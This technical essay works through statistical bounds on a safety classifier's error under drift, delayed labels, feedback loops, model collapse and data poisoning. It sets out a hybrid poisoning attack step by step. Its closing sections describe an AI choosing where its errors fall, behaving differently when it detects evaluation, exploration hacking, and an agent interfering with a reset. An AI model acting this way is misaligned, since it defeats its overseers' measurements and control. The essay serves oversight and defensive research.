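An operator who runs a separate test every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The union bound prevents this, but it requires a fixed number of tests. Sequential tests allow the operator to check after every label. Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas proposed this for deployed models in 2021. The simplest version resembles gambling against the claim that the error rate is at most 5%:

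1. Start with one unit of imaginary money.
2. After each audited request, multiply the money by 1.6 if the classifier erred and by 0.968 if it did not. These are the ratios 8%/5% and 92%/95%, which suit a test for a rise to 8%.
3. Raise the alarm if the money ever reaches 20 units.

If the error rate is 5% or less, the money does not grow on average, whatever happened earlier. The probability that it ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1/20, by an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. This holds however often the operator looks and however the error rate drifts, as long as the rate stays at or below 5%. If the rate is 8% from the start, the alarm goes off after roughly 400 labels on average.

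This version reacts slowly to a later change. The money shrinks while the classifier errs on only 2% of requests, and after 1,000 labels so little is left that a rise to 8% would take about 3,000 more labels to trigger the alarm. E. S. Page's 1954 method resets the money to one unit whenever it falls lower, which cuts this delay to roughly 1,000 labels. The reset makes false alarms certain in the long run, but with the alarm set at 10,000 units, the average time to the first one is at least 10,000 labels.

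### Late and costly labels

Reviewers may need days to label a request, and in other fields the true outcome may take months to appear. If the newest labelled example is 5,000 steps old and Δ is 0.00001, the delay can add as much as 5 percentage points to the error, whichever window the operator chooses.

Delay also weakens the online adjustment. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that with a delay of τ steps, the method splits into τ separate, interleaved sequences. With a delay of five, the first sequence handles predictions 1, 6, 11 and so on. In the operator's case, each sequence can deviate from its target by up to 199 misses, so a delay of 1,000 requests allows a total deviation of 199,000. It would take about 10 million requests to guarantee a miss rate within 2 percentage points of the target, compared with 10,000 without a delay.

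In practice, the effect of delay depends on how long patterns last. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by how long past errors remain informative. In simulations, this ratio predicted performance well when errors were correlated from one step to the next, but less well when the process switched between hidden states.

A bound on overall error needs labels for a random sample that includes requests the classifier passed. The labels an operator gets without extra work, such as appeals from users whose requests it blocked, cover only one kind of error, because nobody appeals when the classifier lets an unsafe request through.

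Automatic labellers are another option, and their accuracy can sometimes be estimated without true labels. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor et al., 2023) does this from how often the labellers agree. If labellers i and j are right with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ and err independently, their rate of agreement minus their rate of disagreement is (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1). Suppose this difference is 0.48 for labellers 1 and 2, 0.32 for 1 and 3, and 0.24 for 2 and 3. Then (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so labeller 1 is right 90% of the time, labeller 2 80% and labeller 3 70%. The algorithm chooses how much past data to use by comparing windows, much as Mazzetto and Upfal's does.

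The method requires every labeller to beat chance. More importantly, it requires their errors to be independent, which is doubtful if the labellers are language models with similar training data. If three labellers make the same mistake, they agree with each other and the method overestimates their accuracy. The guarantee also requires a lot of data. If each labeller is right at least 70% of the time, estimating their accuracies to within 5 points takes about 15 million unlabelled requests, even without drift. Mazzetto and colleagues report good results in experiments, but the operator should use such labels to look for problems and rely on human labels for the bound.

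### When the model changes its own traffic

Releasing a classifier can cause drift, as when users rephrase blocked requests. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction and studied what happens when an operator keeps retraining on data shaped by its latest model.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and training sets it to the average of some quantity in the traffic. The average would be 1 if users didn't react to the model, but their reactions shift it to 1 + sθ. If s is 0.5 and θ starts at 0, successive rounds of retraining give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2, where retraining changes nothing. If s is 1.5, the values grow without limit. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining converges if users' reactions are weak enough compared with how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Their proof requires a smooth loss, so it doesn't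 cover the plain error rate.

A model that has stopped changing between retrainings is the best one for the traffic it produces, but a different model might produce traffic that is easier to classify. To measure error on the new traffic, the operator can release the new classifier to a random 5% of users and audit their requests before releasing it to everyone else. This shows how individual users react, but it may miss tricks that spread only after a full release.

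### Training on model outputs

A stronger feedback loop arises when a model's outputs become training data for its successor. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models became steadily worse when each generation trained on text generated by the previous one, an effect they called model collapse.

Rare content disappears first. Suppose one request in 10,000 is about a certain topic, and each generation trains only on 10,000 examples from its predecessor. There is a 37% chance that the first sample contains no examples of the topic, in which case no later generation can recover it. After ten generations, the chance that the topic has disappeared is about 84%. Its loss would barely change the average error measured in an audit.

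Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in 2024 that developers usually add new data to old data instead of replacing it. In a simple case, each generation estimates an average from n examples. If each generation uses only its predecessor's outputs, the expected squared error after ten generations is ten times what it was after the first. If the real data and all earlier outputs remain in the training set, the error is 1.55 times as large after ten generations and stays below 1.65 times however many follow.

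Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues replied later that year that even 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse. They used "collapse" differently, to mean that a larger training set stops improving the model. If 1% of the examples come from a source whose average is wrong by b, the estimated average is wrong by 0.01b at any sample size. An attacker who controls a fixed fraction of the data has much the same effect. In 2025 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and argued that the most alarming predictions assume unrealistic conditions.

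The theoretical results are compatible, since keeping real data can stop errors from growing without removing the errors that a fixed share of synthetic data introduces. In practice, the harm from synthetic data depends on its quality and on how much real data remains. The clearest danger for the operator is using the classifier's own decisions as labels, because its measured error on those examples would be zero, whatever its true error.

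## Combining the corrections into one claim

The corrections for tampering, dependence and distribution shift each assumed the file had only one problem, but the operator may face all three at once. Suppose its 10,000 held-out requests come from 500 conversations of 20 near-identical requests each, somebody may have altered 1% of the requests, and the total variation distance between the old traffic and the new is at most 5%. The classifier errs on 2% of the requests in the file.

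### Adding up the limit

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, describe three steps between clean data and the data a model meets in use: contamination, sampling and distribution shift. Each of the operator's corrections accounts for one of these steps:

1. An attacker who altered 1% of the file could have hidden errors on up to 1% of it. The error rate on the file as drawn is therefore at most 3%.
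2. With 500 independent conversations, the sampling margin at 95% confidence is 5.47 points. The true error on the old traffic is at most 8.47%.
3. The shift adds at most 5 points, so the error on the new traffic is at most 13.47%.

| Term | Points | Basis | Effect of more data from the old traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the file | 2 | Measured | None expected |
| Tampering | 1 | Proved, for an assumed budget of 1% | Falls only if the attacker is limited to a fixed number of changes |
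| Sampling | 5.47 | Proved, if the conversations are independent | Falls with the square root of the number of conversations |
| Shift | 5 | Proved, for an assumed distance of 5% | None |

The limit allows for the worst case in every term at once, so it is not an estimate of the classifier's error in use, which could easily be close to 2%.

Collecting 2,000 conversations instead of 500 would halve the sampling margin and lower the limit to 10.74%. But if an attacker can always alter 1% of the conversations, collecting more from the old traffic cannot lower the limit below 8%. Labelling 1,000 requests from the new country would help much more. The earlier limit from those labels was 5.87%, and it would rise only to 6.87% with the same allowance for tampering.

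The 95% confidence applies only to the sampling step, since the operator assumed the other two numbers. If the operator measures one of them instead, that measurement could also be wrong, so the two steps must share the 5% chance of error. Suppose reviewers relabel about 370 randomly chosen requests and find no altered labels. With 97.5% confidence, at most 1% of the labels in the file are altered. The sampling margin must also hold with 97.5% confidence, which widens it to 6.07 points. The total of 14.07% then holds with 95% confidence. This check would miss an attacker who swapped difficult requests for easy ones with correct labels.

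### Wording the claim so that others can check it

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. They break the main claim into smaller ones, attach evidence to each, and list "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence. The operator's claim could take a similar form:

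> With 95% confidence over the draw of the held-out conversations, the classifier released on 1 March misclassifies at most 13.5% of April's requests, provided that (a) nobody used the held-out file to build or choose the classifier; (b) the 500 conversations are a random sample of the February log; (c) tampering changed at most 100 of the 10,000 requests or their labels; and (d) the total variation distance between April's labelled requests and February's is at most 5%.

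| Condition | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Separate file | Dated hash of the classifier; record of who opened the file | A copy of the file in the training data |
| (b) Random draw | Hash of the log; public seed; list of positions drawn | An employee deleted conversations before the log closed |
| (c) Tampering | Access records; relabelling of a random part | One dishonest contractor supplied more than 1% of the labels |
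| (d) Shift | Comparison of February and April traffic | A new language makes up more than 5% of requests |

Condition (d) is the weakest because samples can show that the distance is above 5% but generally cannot show that it is below. The claim therefore names a month, so that once April is over the operator can replace the condition with an audit of April's requests. The claim does not cover the error rate on unsafe requests alone, for which the operator would need a separate bound.

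### Where simple addition gives the wrong answer

Some corrections change the size of others. Choosing the best of 1,000 versions of the classifier adds about 1 point to the margin for 10,000 independent requests. For 500 conversations it adds about 4.5 points, raising the margin to √(ln(1,000/0.05)/1,000), or 9.95 points, and the limit to 17.95%.

The order of the steps can matter too. The tighter relative-entropy inequality gives a wider margin at an error rate of 3% than at 2%, unlike Hoeffding's. The correct calculation therefore adds the percentage point for tampering first and applies the inequality to 3%, which gives a limit of 5.25% for 500 conversations. Adding the point to the earlier limit of 3.93% instead would give 4.93%. The shift raises the correct limit to 10.25%.

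Removing duplicates can help an attacker. Labelling only one request from each conversation leaves the sampling margin unchanged, but if the attacker can alter 100 requests whatever the size of the file, the share it can alter rises from 1% to 20%, and the limit rises from 13.47% to 32.47%. Reweighting can also help an attacker. If the operator gives each Spanish request a weight of 10 to match the new traffic, 100 altered Spanish requests can hide 10 points of error instead of 1.

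Shortening the window to deal with drift also raises the attacker's share. If 25 recent examples are bad, they make up 0.25% of the latest 10,000 but 0.86% of the latest 2,900. With d = 10, the drift rate used earlier and every constant set to 1, the shorter window reduces the error from sampling and drift by about 4.5 points but raises the rate for targeted poisoning, √(dη), from 15.8% to 29.4%. The same conflict arises in held-out measurement. Using only the latest 2,500 requests lowered the operator's limit from 8.22% to 5.70%. If an attacker may have altered 100 of those 2,500, the full file gives the lower limit, 9.22% compared with 9.70% for the shorter window.

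The damage from corrupting a given share of the data also depends on what the share is measured against. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) analyses a model that learns a task through k − 1 intermediate steps, so n training examples contain (k − 1)n intermediate values. Flipping n/2 of those values is enough to make training fail. With 50 intermediate steps, that is 1% of the intermediate values.

Li and colleagues prove a guarantee for training under both poisoning and shift. They measure the shift by Wasserstein distance, the average distance examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. Their algorithm works for linear models with certain convex losses and data whose variance is bounded in every direction. If an attacker replaces a fraction ε of the examples, the algorithm comes within order √ε of the lowest possible worst-case loss, and collecting more data does not close this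 gap.

The proof handles poisoning and distribution shift separately. Li and colleagues criticise earlier methods that enlarge the uncertainty set to cover both, because those methods treat poisoned training examples much as if they would also appear in deployment.

### Poisoned training followed by altered inputs

An attacker can also combine poisoning with changes to the inputs the trained model receives. In *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) call this a hybrid attack and prove that it can make learning impossible even if the attacker removes only a tiny share of the training data and adds nothing.

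Suppose each request has 10,000 independent yes-or-no features, and each is "yes" half the time. Rule A flags a request if its first 12 features are all "yes". Rule B also requires the 13th to be "yes". The attack then works as follows:

1. The rules disagree only on requests whose first 12 features are "yes" and whose 13th is "no". That is one request in 8,192.
2. The attacker deletes all such requests from the training data, about 122 in a million. The remaining examples are genuine and have correct labels.
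3. The learner cannot tell which rule is correct. If it picks the wrong one, it errs on 0.012% of ordinary requests.
4. Later, the attacker changes up to 13 features of a request so that it falls where the rules disagree. The classifier then errs every time.

If A is the correct rule and the learner chose B, every altered request is unsafe and gets through.

The general proof does not assume that the errors follow such a simple pattern. It uses concentration of measure, which also explained why a few replacements can make almost any sample bad. With 10,000 features of this kind, changing about 370 is enough to make the classifier err on 99% of requests, even if it originally erred on only half of the requests where the rules disagree.

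Neither part of the attack does this alone. Deletions alone add 0.012% to the error. If the attacker can only alter inputs, a learner with enough clean data identifies the correct rule exactly, leaving no errors for the attacker to exploit. This requires rules stored with finite precision, and the number of examples needed may grow exponentially with the number of features. Under the hybrid attack, no amount of data is enough, because the attacker removes the same small share of the file whatever its size.

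The theorem assumes that small changes can move most inputs into any set that isn't extremely rare. This is true of many standard mathematical distributions, but Diochnos and colleagues did not prove it for images or speech. They also judge each answer by the correct label of the altered input. Other researchers require the learner to recover the label of the original input, and found that robust learning then needs only polynomially more data than ordinary learning. It is an open question whether hybrid attacks can make learning impossible in that setting.

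The operator's 13.47% limit holds only while altered requests and all other changes together stay within the 5% allowed for shift, and even then every altered request could succeed.

### Poison in a model that keeps learning

In continual learning, a model learns from a series of datasets, perhaps a new one each month. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study methods that limit how far each update can move the model from its previous version. They show that, in general, none of these methods can guarantee that the model approaches the best one if an attacker poisons a constant share of the datasets. The result requires the attacker either to push the data in a consistent direction or to add noise whose variance grows at least in proportion to the number of datasets.

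One parameter is enough for their proof. Suppose its correct value is 10, and each month's data give a noisy measurement of it. The model's new value is a weighted average of its old value and the measurement. If an attacker adds 1 to every measurement and the influence of the starting value fades, the model's average value approaches 11. If that influence never fades, a model with the wrong starting value won't reach 10 even on clean data. The result for noise follows because averaging T measurements divides the variance by at most T. If the variance grows in proportion to T, averaging doesn't help.

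This attacker poisons every dataset, which few real attackers could do. But a plain average has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If an attacker adds 1 to one measurement in ten, the average stays 0.1 too high, however many months pass.

Hu and Duan obtain guarantees against weaker attackers. One defence handles an attacker who poisons only K of T datasets but can change those by any amount. It compares consecutive updates and discards the latest two when the difference looks abnormal. The remaining error is of order K²/T, so if K doubles, T must quadruple to keep K²/T the same. Another defence handles an attacker who may poison every dataset but adds only bounded noise with no consistent direction. In a special case, its error falls in proportion to 1/T.

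Both proofs are for linear regression in which the attacker changes only labels and the correct rule never changes. They therefore exclude changes in the rule, which are one of the main reasons for retraining. In an experiment on small photographs, Hu and Duan poisoned ten of 100 datasets. Their method detected all ten, although the model's accuracy gave no clear sign of the attack.

Drift makes such attacks harder to recognise, because a poisoned dataset can look like a genuine change in the traffic. Mazzetto and Upfal's method would respond to a large enough change in recent labels by training only on the newest examples. If an attacker caused the change, those examples contain the most poison.

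### Why rare errors may not be harmless

An average error rate counts every error equally, whether it happened by chance or an attacker searched for it. A capable AI system might also choose its own errors, a possibility the UK AI Security Institute discusses in a post on its alignment research. Learning theory usually guarantees success in all but a small fraction of cases and treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed. In the worst case for safety, the model controls where those failures occur.

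Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, errs on 0.1% of them, and could cause serious harm with five bad actions in one run. If its errors are independent, about 0.37% of runs contain five or more. If it can choose when to err, it could make five errors in every fifth run and none in the others. Its error rate would still be 0.1%, but 20% of its runs would be harmful.

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues, several of whom work at the institute, concerns an agent that does research inside an AI company. They assume that every error has the worst possible effect, and argue that the agent cannot make enough errors in one run to cause unacceptable harm. To make that argument, the company needs a limit on the number of errors in each run, which a low average error rate does not guarantee.

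A model that can tell evaluation from use also breaks the assumption that test data and deployment data come from the same distribution. Suppose it classifies 90% of real uses and 10% of tests as real use. The total variation distance between the test and deployment distributions is then at least 80%. This difference may be harmless if the model's answers don't depend on it, but a model that errs exactly when it classifies an input as real use would have an error rate of 10% in tests and 90% in use. *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, describes a worst case in which a model seems aligned throughout training and pursues harmful goals once deployed.

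An operator can avoid this problem by measuring the error rate on a sample of real decisions, chosen after the model has made them. The model's behaviour then cannot depend on which decisions reviewers will check. However, the reviewers must be able to recognise an error, and it may already have done harm by the time they check it.

### What the proposed answers leave unproved

Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training the agent while it is in use, through debate, in which AI systems argue about whether an answer is right and a judge decides. Let ρ be the largest loss that a single decision can cause, and k the number of decisions between updates. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, is of order ρk√T, so the average loss per decision is of order ρk/√T. For k = 100, and ignoring constants, this average is 0.1ρ after a million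 decisions and 0.01ρ after 100 million. If training itself leaves an error rate of ε′, the guarantee on the average loss never falls below about ε′ρ.

The guarantee limits only the average error, so a single severe error can still occur. It also depends on unbiased feedback, and in Hu and Duan's example a constant bias in the data left a constant error in the model. The model might also avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule it out reliably, and they say their argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques.

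Abstention reduces errors if the system can recognise doubtful cases. But a model that errs deliberately can't be relied on to abstain, so an independent check would have to reject its answers. Abstention also removes difficult cases from the feedback used in training. The UK AI Security Institute lists as an open problem whether a system can abstain on unsafe questions and still guarantee a limited total loss.

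Repeated checks can also fail together. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the company uses the agent's research paper only if it passes several debates. If each debate independently missed a flaw 10% of the time, three would all miss it 0.1% of the time. But a flaw that exploits a consistent bias in the judge could pass every debate.

Another approach is to limit the damage that any error can do. Buhl and colleagues' agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. Experts still have to judge how many bad actions it would take to cause serious harm, and that number could fall as the agent becomes more capable. Subtly misleading statements could also add up over many runs, and an agent might interfere with the reset. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their case no longer works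 where a single error is enough to cause large-scale harm. The institute would like theorists to derive bounds that connect an adversary's influence to the severity of the harm it could cause, and is not aware of any earlier work on this.
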